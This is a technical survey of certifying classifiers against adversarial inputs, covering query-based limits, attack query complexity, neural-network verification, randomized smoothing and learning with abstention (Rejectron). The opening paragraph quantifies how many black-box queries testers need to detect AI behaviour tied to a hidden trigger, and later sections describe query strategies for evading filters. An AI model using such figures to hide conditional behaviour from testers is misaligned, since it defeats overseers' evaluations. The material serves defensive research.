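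If the classifier assigns the label 1 to a small disc instead of a single point, a finite number of queries is enough, but it may be large. The unit disc has 10,000 times the area of a disc of radius 0.01, so a certifier needs at least 10,000 queries per example to guarantee hitting the small disc. In ten dimensions, it needs at least 10^20. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives similar limits for testing AI models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition. If each random query meets the condition with probability one in a million, testers need about three million queries to detect it with 95% confidence. For adaptive testers, the paper's lower bound on the worst-case error stays above zero until they have made a million queries.

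### Witness sets

In the successful cases, the certifier queried a few points whose labels determined whether x was in the margin area. Ashtiani and colleagues call such a set a witness set for x if it works for every classifier in H. For the diamond, the witness set is x and the four corners.

They also give a condition under which finite witness sets exist. Each classifier in H splits U(x) into a part it labels 1 and a part it labels 0. A nonempty part is minimal if no other classifier's nonempty part with the same label lies strictly inside it. If each label has only finitely many minimal parts, and every nonempty part contains a minimal one with the same label, then x together with one point from each minimal part is a witness set.

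To see why, suppose h labels x as 0. If x is in the margin area, h labels some part of U(x) as 1. This part contains a minimal part, so it contains one of the chosen points, and querying that point reveals the label 1. Conversely, any chosen point with label 1 is a successful alteration. The same argument applies when h labels x as 1, with the labels swapped.

For halfspaces and the diamond, the minimal parts are the four corners. For halfspaces and the disc, every point on the circle is a minimal part, because a halfspace can touch the disc only at that point. For the single-point classifiers, every point of U(x) is a minimal part.

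The published theorem states that the class is certifiable if there are finitely many minimal parts at each x, but it needs two more conditions. First, every part must contain a minimal one, which the proof uses as an unstated assumption. Thresholds violate this condition if U(x) is an interval without its endpoints. Every part then contains a smaller one, so there are no minimal parts, and any finite set of queries misses thresholds close enough to an endpoint. Second, the size of the witness sets must have a single upper limit for all x. Suppose the k-th input has k possible alterations, and each classifier in H gives label 1 to just one alteration of one input. Every witness set is finite, but for any fixed query budget there is an input with too many alterations to check.

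A perfect attacker finds a successful alteration for every input that has one. If it is also non-adaptive, meaning that it chooses all its queries before seeing any answers, then the points it queries for x form a witness set, because it must be able to determine from the answers whether a successful alteration exists. A deterministic adaptive attacker that makes q queries also gives a finite witness set, consisting of the 2^q − 1 points it might query. Adaptivity can therefore save many queries, but it cannot make certification possible where every witness set is infinite.

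The converse fails, because a certifier can determine that a harmful alteration exists without finding it. Suppose every classifier with a private point near x also labels a fixed point b outside U(x) as 1, and the only other classifier labels everything 0. A certifier can tell whether x is vulnerable by querying b once, but an attacker may still have to search all the possible private points.

### Certification in many dimensions

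In p dimensions, an ℓ1 ball has 2p corners, so certifying halfspaces takes 2p + 1 queries per example, or 1,569 queries for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. If the adversary can instead change every coordinate by up to r, U(x) is a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, which is a cube with 2^p corners, or about 10^236 for the same image.

With some tolerance, a certifier of halfspaces can avoid querying all the corners. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, recount how Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek reverse-engineered linear classifiers in 2005 with a separate search along each feature. The same idea yields a certifier, by the following derivation. Starting from x, the certifier moves along each coordinate axis and finds, by repeatedly narrowing the range, roughly how far it has to go before the label changes. If these distances are t₁, …,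 t_p, the adversary can cross the boundary exactly when

r/t₁ + r/t₂ + … + r/t_p ≥ 1.

Very distant crossings add little to the sum, so the certifier can stop looking beyond some distance. For p = 100 and γ = 0.1, about 1,100 queries per example are enough. However, some of these queries are at points more than 2,000 times as far from x as the adversary can reach, and such points may not exist if inputs have a limited range, as pixel values do.

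Nelson and colleagues studied the problem from the attacker's side. Their example is a spammer who queries a filter to find the smallest change that gets a message through. They assume that one of the filter's two regions is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its points. If the region around x is convex, the 2p corners still settle the matter for an ℓ1 ball, by the same reasoning as for halfspaces. For an ℓ2 ball, they prove that finding the smallest change to within a factor of 1 + γ takes at least

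((1 + γ)² / ((1 + γ)² − 1))^((p − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case.

The bound applies to tolerant certification as well. Suppose that every queried point within 1 + γ of x has the same label as x, and that every point farther away has the other label. The region around x could be the whole ball of radius 1 + γ, or it could be only the smallest convex shape that contains the queried points in that ball. To rule out a successful attack, the certifier needs a shape that contains the entire unit ball. In the plane a polygon with a few corners is enough, but in many dimensions the shape needs exponentially many corners. For p = 100, the queries per example compare as follows:

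| Adversary's set | Halfspaces | Any convex region around x |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | 201 | 201 |
| ℓ2 ball, γ = 0.1 | about 1,000 | more than 10^37 |
| ℓ∞ ball, γ = 0.1 | about 1,100 | exponential in p |

If the other region is the convex one, Nelson and colleagues give a randomized method that works for all three norms. Its number of queries grows like p^5, up to logarithmic factors, and p^5 is 10 billion for p = 100. The attacker must already know one point in that region, and the region must have some volume. These conditions are needed because the region that a single-point classifier labels 1 is convex, but nobody can find it.

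### How many queries an attacker needs

If an outsider needs many queries to find a classifier's weaknesses, an attacker might too. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering every possible input. In the paper's main definition, the attack succeeds if the plan causes at least half as many errors as the best attack by someone who knows the classifier exactly.

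An attacker who makes q queries, each with two possible answers, can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers and so can choose among at most 2^q plans. If each plan works against at most a fraction s of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs at least about log₂(1/s) queries. If s is one in a million, that is about 20 queries. The bound is high when the decision boundary varies greatly between training sets.

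Głuch and Urbanke apply this to nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their example, the inputs lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class. Small stretches of the boundary depend on different training examples, so the attacker learns little about one stretch by querying another. The attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the training set to achieve a certain constant fraction of the maximum damage. If the learner fits a straight line instead, Głuch and Urbanke expect the attacker to locate it with two short searches, regardless of the number of training examples.

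In another example, the inputs lie on two concentric spheres, and a network with quadratic units learns an ellipsoid as its boundary. They prove a lower bound proportional to the dimension for a simplified pattern of errors, but extending it to the network itself relies partly on conjecture. Describing an ellipsoid in p dimensions takes on the order of p² numbers, so they expect about that many queries to be enough for an attack.

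Their most general guarantee is stronger for more accurate classifiers. Suppose the classifier has ordinary error δ and robust risk η, and that at every point the adversary can reach, a random training set leads to a mistake with probability at most Cδ. Then an attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. With C = 1, a robust risk of 1/2 and an ordinary error of one in a million, the guarantee is only 18 queries, which any real attacker can make.

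Even a high bound of this kind would not mean that certification requires many queries. A certifier checks the neighborhoods of a few hundred sampled inputs, whereas this attacker must plan for the whole distribution. The attacker's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to succeed against most classifiers that one algorithm produces, not against every member of a class.

### When the certifier can read the weights

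A white-box certifier, which knows the classifier's parameters, can easily certify halfspaces and discs by computing the distance from x to the boundary and checking whether it is at most 1. The black-box impossibility comes from missing information, so unlimited computing power would not remove it. For neural networks, the weights contain all the necessary information, but extracting it can take too long.

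Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a harmful input exists. The complementary problem, confirming that none exists, is coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves this even for networks of width four.

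*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is hard. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause is NP-complete. Soltanalian turns the formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause. The network's maximum output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. With 90 clauses, the maximum is 30 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 29⅔ if it isn't. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever exceeds 29⅔ can therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

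Soltanalian shows that such cases remain hard after small random changes to every weight, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. Their hardness therefore does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The theorem still concerns worst-case networks and does not imply that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

Complete verifiers, which always reach a correct answer, rely on each ReLU being either on or off. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) describes how existing tools represent the states as yes-or-no variables in an optimization problem, or use logical solvers that split the problem into cases. Fifty units with undetermined states could produce about 10^15 cases, although a good verifier rules out many of them at once.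 Incomplete verifiers solve an easier approximation of the problem and sometimes fail to certify a robust network.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) combines a verifier of this kind with random sampling. For each sampled input, the certifier uses a local robustness oracle to find the distance to the nearest point with a different label, and records the classifier's confidence in its prediction. If no sampled input has both high confidence and low robustness, such inputs are probably rare in the whole distribution. The required sample size does not depend on the number of input dimensions or on the classifier, because the proof uses only the distance and confidence for each input. By the paper's formula, finding no such inputs in a sample of about 1,100 is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that they make up less than 5% of the distribution.

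This makes the number of examples manageable, but the difficult computation still falls to the oracle. An exact oracle needs the weights and can be very slow. Blohm and colleagues also allow an attack algorithm as the oracle, but the guarantee then covers only the weaknesses that algorithm can find.

### How much depends on the worst case

The impossibility result for discs relies on a distribution that places many inputs almost exactly one disc radius from the boundary. If inputs are spread out, a small query budget is enough even without any tolerance. Suppose they are evenly spread over a square with side length 10, and the certifier queries eight evenly spaced points on the unit circle around each sampled input. It misses a vulnerable input only if the boundary is between cos(22.5°), or about 0.92, and 1 away. Such inputs lie in two strips along the boundary line, which together cover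 at most 2.2% of the square. With 16 points per circle, the figure falls to about 0.5%. This approach requires advance knowledge that the distribution is spread out in this way.

Succeeding for every h is also demanding. For any particular halfspace that cuts into the disc, some finite number of evenly spaced queries will reveal it. But this number depends on how deeply the halfspace cuts, so a certifier that has found nothing cannot determine whether it has made enough queries.

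A certifier can instead check only whether most alterations are harmless, as in the probabilistic robustness that Robey advocates. It can then draw random points from U(x), whatever the class and the number of dimensions. If at least 1% of the alterations change the label, 459 random queries will find one with 99% probability. This test would almost certainly miss harmful alterations confined to a thin slice or a single point of U(x). *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020) notes that the robustness level against random noise is never lower than the worst-case level, so a classifier can do well against noise and still have a serious weakness.

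The assumption that h belongs to H is harder to justify. Ashtiani and colleagues motivate certification with a supplier whom the user has no reason to trust. But the five-query test for the diamond is valid only if the classifier is a halfspace, and label queries alone cannot prove that it is. A supplier could take a halfspace and change its label at one point near each honest input. The altered classifier would almost certainly pass the test, even though an adversary who knew those points could make it fail on every input.

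## Certifying a smoothed version of the classifier

A supplier can hide a weakness at a single point, where label queries will almost certainly miss it. Randomized smoothing makes such a weakness harmless. The user builds a new classifier, g, which runs the supplied classifier f on many noisy copies of each input and returns the label f gives most often. The user can then query f to prove, for one input at a time and with a chosen confidence, that no small change to the input alters g's answer. The method works for any f, including a neural network of any size.

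Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define g(x) as the label c with the highest probability

P[ f(x + η) = c ],

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

This is compatible with the impossibility of certifying arbitrary classifiers, because the certificate applies to g, not f. Suppose f is a halfspace whose supplier has changed the label at one point near each of a million honest inputs. Gaussian noise hits those points with probability zero, so g is the original halfspace. A user who submits an input to f without the noise and the vote has no guarantee.

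### Why the vote is stable

Let a be the probability of the most likely label under the noise, and b the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same label everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)).

Φ⁻¹(a) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction a of the probability to its left. Since b is at most 1 − a, R is at least σ·Φ⁻¹(a), the bound certifiers normally use. For σ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(a) is about 1.28, which gives a radius of about 0.64.

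To see why, suppose there are two labels and the adversary moves x by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that f gives the winning label to some region containing 90% of the original cloud. In the worst case, this region leaves out the points whose probability the move increases most, which are those farthest in the direction of the move. The region is then a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to the move and 0.64 from x. After a move of 0.3, the boundary is 0.34 from the new centre, and the halfspace still contains 75% of the cloud. Its share falls to one half only after a move of 0.64. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, implies that no other region containing 90% of the original cloud would contain a smaller share after the same move.

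Since f could be this halfspace, nobody can prove a larger radius from a alone. Also knowing b can help when there are more than two labels. With a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the shorter formula gives no certificate, but the full one gives a radius of about 0.26. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that knowing b matters most at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out.

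### How many queries a radius takes

For a neural network, the certifier has to estimate the winning label's probability under noise by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. If the bound is above 1/2, the certifier reports the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. At a failure rate of 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.63 if 90,000 of 100,000 copies receive the winning label. If 900 of 1,000 do, the radius is only about 0.55.

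Even a unanimous vote does not prove that a = 1. If the true probability is a, then n votes all agree with probability a^n, so at failure rate δ the certifier can conclude only that a is at least δ^(1/n). This limits the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(δ^(1/n)). For δ = 0.001, the limits are:

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on a | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
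| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ |

At the bottom of the table, ten times as many queries increase the certified radius by only about 0.5σ to 0.6σ. In practice, a much larger radius requires more noise, which makes the inputs harder to classify.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates, argues that a failure rate of even 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. However, lowering the rate reduces the certified radius only slightly. At a failure rate of one in a million, 100,000 unanimous votes still certify a radius of 3.6σ.

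Computing time is a bigger problem. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 such images. Predicting a label without a radius takes far fewer queries, and Cohen and colleagues did it with 100 queries in 0.15 seconds. However, an adversary who moves an input almost as far as the certified radius can make the vote nearly a tie, and a predictor that uses few queries will then often abstain.

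For halfspaces, smoothing also gives a tolerant certifier. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a halfspace unchanged and that R equals the distance to the boundary. With σ = 1, about 2,600 queries are enough to distinguish a boundary at distance 1 from one at distance 1.1 with 95% confidence, in any number of dimensions.

### Small changes to every pixel

If the adversary can change each of p coordinates by up to r, the total ℓ2 change can be as large as r√p. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of R/√p. A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, so √p is about 388. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0016. That is less than half a brightness step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

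Researchers often study adversaries who can change every pixel by up to 8 steps. Certifying robustness to these changes requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range of a pixel.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. But three papers from February 2020, each making somewhat different assumptions, found that no kind of noise avoids the factor of √p for the ℓ∞ norm.

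*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise that is independent in each coordinate, with the same symmetric distribution and standard deviation σ. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. The noise in this sum has standard deviation σ√p, but an adversary who raises every coordinate by r raises the sum by rp. A change on the order of σ/√p per coordinate is therefore enough to change the label. With two labels and a = 0.9, the paper's bound is at most 1.75 times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies. Noise spread evenly over a cube is much worse for ℓ∞, with a radius that shrinks like 1/p.

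In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow any noise distribution, including one with dependent coordinates, but require the same distribution to work for every base classifier. The noise must then look almost the same after any shift the adversary can make, because otherwise some base classifier could detect the shift. These shifts include at least p/2 mutually perpendicular ones with lengths on the order of r√p, and the noise must be spread out in all of these directions. Its variance must therefore grow in proportion to p in at least 99% of the coordinates.

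The constants in this theorem are too weak to settle the question for real images. For changes of 8 steps and a gap of 0.5 between the top two label probabilities, the proof requires noise of only about 0.6 per pixel, which is within the range that ImageNet classifiers already use. Gaussian noise would have to be about 18 per pixel.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the broadest result, which covers any certificate that uses only the label probabilities, even if the noise distribution varies from input to input. It assumes that smoothing is still useful, meaning that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier gives noticeably different votes. The certifiable ℓ∞ radius is then at most on the order of 1/√p. For a general ℓq norm with q > 2, all three papers have p^(1/2 − 1/q) in place of √p, so the dependence on p disappears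 as q approaches 2.

These results do not imply that the same photographs are harder to certify at a higher resolution, because larger images tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. If the smaller image is enough to classify, σ can be four times as large at the higher resolution, which exactly offsets the growth of √p. The theorem of Yang and colleagues does not apply to such heavy noise, because its condition requires the vote to register a large change in a single pixel, which few image classifiers need to do.

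Yang and colleagues suggest another way around the barrier, which is to collect more information about f than its label probabilities. They cite a method that does this but is about 100 times slower. Changing the noise does help for ℓ1, where the total change across all pixels is limited. With 100,000 queries per image, cube-shaped noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 1 from 40% to 49%.

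### Certified accuracy on photographs

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows an adversary to change one pixel value by 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

The base classifier has to recognize very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise in a 224 by 224 image has a total length of roughly 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

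Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let a second smoothed classifier choose the noise level for each image. An adversary who could change this choice would invalidate the certificate, because the proof compares two clouds with the same σ. The second classifier therefore certifies its choice as well, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. These are the ImageNet results at a failure rate of 0.001, with 100,000 queries in the 2019 row and 10,000 in the others:

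| Method | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019, best σ for each radius | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | – | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

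The 0% results from the sampling limit, since 10,000 votes at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.6. Choosing σ for each image avoids this drop, but a single well-chosen σ does better at every radius in the table. The noise also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Without smoothing, the classifier used in the two denoising rows is right on 88.6% of clean images.

On CIFAR-10, denoising with σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 and 35.3% at 0.75, again with 10,000 queries.

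Other recent work mostly reduces the computation needed. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to both denoise and classify. It improved on diffusion denoising by an average of 5.3% on ImageNet, with about 1/85 of the computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a method that is 9 to 12 times as fast as diffusion-based ones but less accurate on ImageNet.

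Some published figures are not comparable with these. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 24.8% on ImageNet at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, and 8.5% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2 with σ = 0.25. The CIFAR-10 radius is eight times the noise level, and standard Gaussian smoothing would need about 10^16 unanimous votes per image to certify it, so these certificates must rely on something other than the label counts described here.

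Average certified radius, another common measure, can be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can score arbitrarily high. For example, a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label labels a tenth of them correctly, and its certified radius on that tenth grows without limit as σ increases.

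### From single certificates to robust risk

Each certificate covers one input, so bounding the robust risk also requires a random sample of labelled inputs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, using about 50 million queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, and allowing for false certificates, we can conclude with 95% confidence that g is correct and robust at that radius on at least 43% of the distribution. This gives only an upper bound on the robust risk of g, since g may also be robust on images that the certifier could not certify.

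In deployment, the user certifies the input that arrives, which the adversary may already have altered. If its certified radius is larger than any change the adversary could have made, g would have given the original input the same label. The certificate does not guarantee that the label is correct.

Harmless changes can also be larger than the certified radius. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one intensity level moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, and no method in the table certifies more than 35% of images at that distance. An input the adversary creates from scratch need not be close to any honest input. It can still receive a certificate with a large radius, but this guarantees only that inputs within that radius get the same label.

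## Test examples with no limit on how they were made

The guarantees so far cover only test inputs in the perturbation set of an honest input. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues drop that restriction in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). In one of their examples, spammers get explicit pictures past image filters by making conspicuous changes, such as putting a large coloured rectangle over the picture. The problem also arises without an adversary. For example, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes.

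In this setting, training inputs come from a distribution P, and test inputs come from any other distribution Q or directly from an adversary. The class H has VC dimension d and contains the true rule f, which labels both training and test inputs. An error is a wrong label for the test input itself, since there may be no original input to compare it with.

### Why the learner must abstain and see the test inputs first

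Let H be the class of intervals, including the empty one. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 5 and have label 0, while all test inputs lie between 6 and 10. The training data would be the same whether the true rule was the interval from 6 to 10 or the empty interval. Any answer on a test input is wrong under one of these rules, so a learner that always answers has an error rate of at least 1/2 under one of them, however much training data it has.

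A learner that may abstain cannot decide where to do so from the training data alone. Suppose P is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and all 10,000 training examples have label 0. The true rule could still assign label 1 to a short interval that holds 1/100,000 of P, because the sample misses such an interval about 90% of the time. If the learner abstains wherever the training data do not determine the label, it abstains in every gap between neighbouring training inputs, which covers practically everything. If it instead accepts 99% of honest inputs, it probably accepts the short interval too and labels it 0. An adversary who finds a single input in that interval can then submit it repeatedly, and the classifier will be wrong every time.

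A learner can detect this repetition if it sees the test inputs before deciding where to abstain. A thousand test inputs in a gap in the training data are suspicious as a group, even if each one looks normal. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give the learner n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled test inputs. Learning with the test inputs known in advance is called transductive learning. They report that nobody had previously proved a guarantee for arbitrary P and Q, even for intervals.

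### What PQ learning guarantees

A selective classifier consists of a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it accepts. It answers h(x) if x is in S, and otherwise it abstains, or rejects x. Two rates measure its performance:

- rej_P is the probability that a random input from P lies outside S.
- err_Q is the probability that a random input from Q lies in S and h mislabels it.

A PQ learner must achieve rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for all distributions P and Q and every true rule in H. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

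It may seem odd to count rejections on P when the classifier will face inputs from Q. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains that a low rejection rate on Q would be ideal but is impossible in general. If Q lies entirely where P has no inputs, as in the first example above, the learner has to reject nearly everything. Counting on P still prevents the learner from rejecting everything, and it limits the rejections on Q as well:

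rej_Q ≤ rej_P + TV(P, Q).

TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, also called the statistical distance. It is 0 when P and Q are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. The inequality holds because we can sample from Q by drawing an input from P and changing it with probability TV(P, Q). The classifier can reject the result only if it rejects the original or the input has changed.

This bound can be far too pessimistic. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns which mushrooms are edible from 100 equally common species. The test inputs are split equally among nine of those species and one new one. The statistical distance is 0.91, mostly because the nine familiar species have become ten times as common. But a classifier that never rejects inputs from P accepts all nine, so it rejects at most 10% of the test inputs. More generally, rejected inputs that are at most ten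 times as likely under Q as under P make up at most 10 × rej_P of the test inputs.

The error rate err_Q is a share of all inputs from Q, including rejected ones, so it can be low even when the learner does badly on the inputs it accepts. If the learner rejects 99% of Q and mislabels the rest, err_Q is only 1%.

### Intervals on a line

For intervals, a simple rule achieves both goals. If some training examples have label 1, everything between the smallest and largest of them must also have label 1. Labels are uncertain only in the gaps between these two examples and the nearest examples with label 0 on either side. The learner rejects inputs in both gaps, so it makes no errors.

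If every training example has label 0, the true interval must fit inside a single gap, but the learner doesn't know which one. It rejects every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answers 0 everywhere else. The learner therefore makes at most k errors.

With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and k = 300, the learner makes errors on at most 3% of the test inputs. At most 33 gaps can contain more than 300 test inputs each. With 95% confidence, no gap contains more than about 0.12% of P, so the learner rejects at most about 4% of P. A smaller k reduces the errors but may make the learner reject more gaps. The error rate is at most k/n and the rejection rate is on the order of 1/k, up to a logarithmic factor, so the best balance is at k near √n, where both rates are near 1/√n.

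### The Rejectron algorithm

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this idea to every class of finite VC dimension. It looks for rival classifiers that fit the training data but disagree with h on many test inputs:

1. Run ERM on the training examples to get h. At first, accept every input.
2. Find the classifier c in H with the highest score. The score is the share of test inputs that are still accepted and on which c disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the share of training inputs on which they disagree.
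3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop and output h with the current set of accepted inputs.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Suppose the classifiers are intervals, the training data are all labeled 0, and h is the empty interval. Each rival then covers the test inputs in the most crowded remaining gap, and Rejectron stops when no gap contains more than εn of them. This is the rule above with k = εn.

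Step 2 needs only ordinary ERM on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training input with the label from h, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite of h's label. A classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset disagrees with h on as many accepted test inputs as possible while agreeing with h on every training input, because an error on one training input counts for more than errors on all n test inputs together.

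The ERM routine must handle datasets that no member of H fits perfectly, which can be much harder than fitting the original examples. The algorithms in the next section don't use such a routine.

### Why it works against a white-box adversary

In the adversarial version of the problem, the learner first trains h. Next, n honest test inputs are drawn from P, and the adversary replaces any number of them with inputs of its choice. The learner then chooses S. The adversary knows the training data, the honest test inputs, f, h and the algorithm. Since Rejectron is deterministic, the adversary can work out which inputs the learner will reject for any test batch it might submit.

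**Few accepted inputs are mislabelled.** The true rule f is in H and agrees with h on every training input, so it is always one of h's rivals. If accepted inputs that h mislabels made up more than a fraction ε of the test batch, f would have a score above ε, and the algorithm would not have stopped. This step doesn't use probability, so it holds for every possible test batch.

**Rejectron never rejects a training input.** A rival that disagrees with h on even one training input loses at least (n + 1)/n points, more than it could gain by disagreeing with h on the entire test batch. So its score is negative, and Rejectron uses only rivals with a positive score.

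**It rarely rejects honest test inputs.** The training inputs and the honest test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. We can therefore imagine drawing 2n inputs and dividing them at random into two halves. The classifier h and at most 1/ε rivals determine what Rejectron rejects, which makes at most 2/ε classifiers in total. Each can label the 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways, so there are at most (2n)^(2d/ε) possible patterns of rejection. If a pattern rejects k of the inputs, all k fall into the test half with probability at most 2^(−k). With probability at least 1 − δ, every pattern that spares all the training inputs therefore rejects at most

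(2d/ε)·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)

honest test inputs. The adversary's batch affects which of these patterns occurs, but the bound covers all of them at once.

The adversary may also add correctly labeled training examples, since these only rule out more rivals. The weight in step 2 must then exceed the new number of training examples.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Lowering ε reduces the errors but allows more rejections. For intervals with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Rejectron may reject up to 29% of the honest test inputs when the error limit is 2%. Raising the error limit to 20% lowers the limit on rejections to 3%. The two limits are about equal when ε is on the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

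When Q is a fixed distribution, the guarantee extends to future inputs from P and Q. With

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n,

Rejectron has rej_P ≤ ε* and err_Q ≤ 2ε* with probability at least 1 − δ. For intervals, with d = 2 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.13 at n = 10,000 and 0.015 at n = 1,000,000. These are the resulting limits:

| Training inputs, and as many test inputs | Errors on the adversary's batch | Honest test inputs rejected | Errors on future inputs from Q | Rejections on future inputs from P |
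|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 26% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Using a hundred times as much data shrinks the limits by a factor of only about 8.5. In ordinary learning, the error bound would shrink almost a hundredfold, because it scales as d/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, the inputs are whole numbers and every classifier in H gives label 1 to exactly d of them. When d = 2 and n = 10,000, P is uniform over the numbers up to 80,000 and Q is uniform over the numbers up to 400, which include the two with label 1. With probability 78%, neither of those two appears in the training data. About 350 of the 400 numbers are then missing from the training data, and the learner cannot tell which two of them have label 1. If it rejects them all, it rejects 0.44%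 of P. If it labels them all 0, it errs on 0.5% of Q. If it labels them all 1, it is wrong about nearly all of them. Without the shift from P to Q, always answering 0 would err on only 0.0025% of inputs.

The learner in this example can know Q exactly, so more test inputs would not help. A second construction shows that more training data cannot make up for a small test batch. With 10,000 test inputs, the adversary picks 141 honest test numbers with label 0 that are missing from the training data, and one missing number with label 1. It submits each of these 142 numbers 70 times and fills the rest of the batch with a harmless number. Rejecting all 142 means rejecting 1.4% of the honest test inputs, while labelling them all 0 causes errors on 0.7% of the batch. For any training set size, there is a P spread thinly enough for this to work. The learner therefore needs at least on the order of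 d/ε² training inputs and d/ε² test inputs to guarantee a total of ε.

### Rejecting without labels

URejectron, an unsupervised variant of Rejectron, chooses S without using labels. In each round it looks for two classifiers in H that agree on all the training inputs but disagree on many of the test inputs, and rejects every input on which they disagree. It has the same error and rejection bounds as Rejectron in the adversarial setting. Because it uses no labels, a user can combine it with a separately trained classifier, including one with more than two labels.

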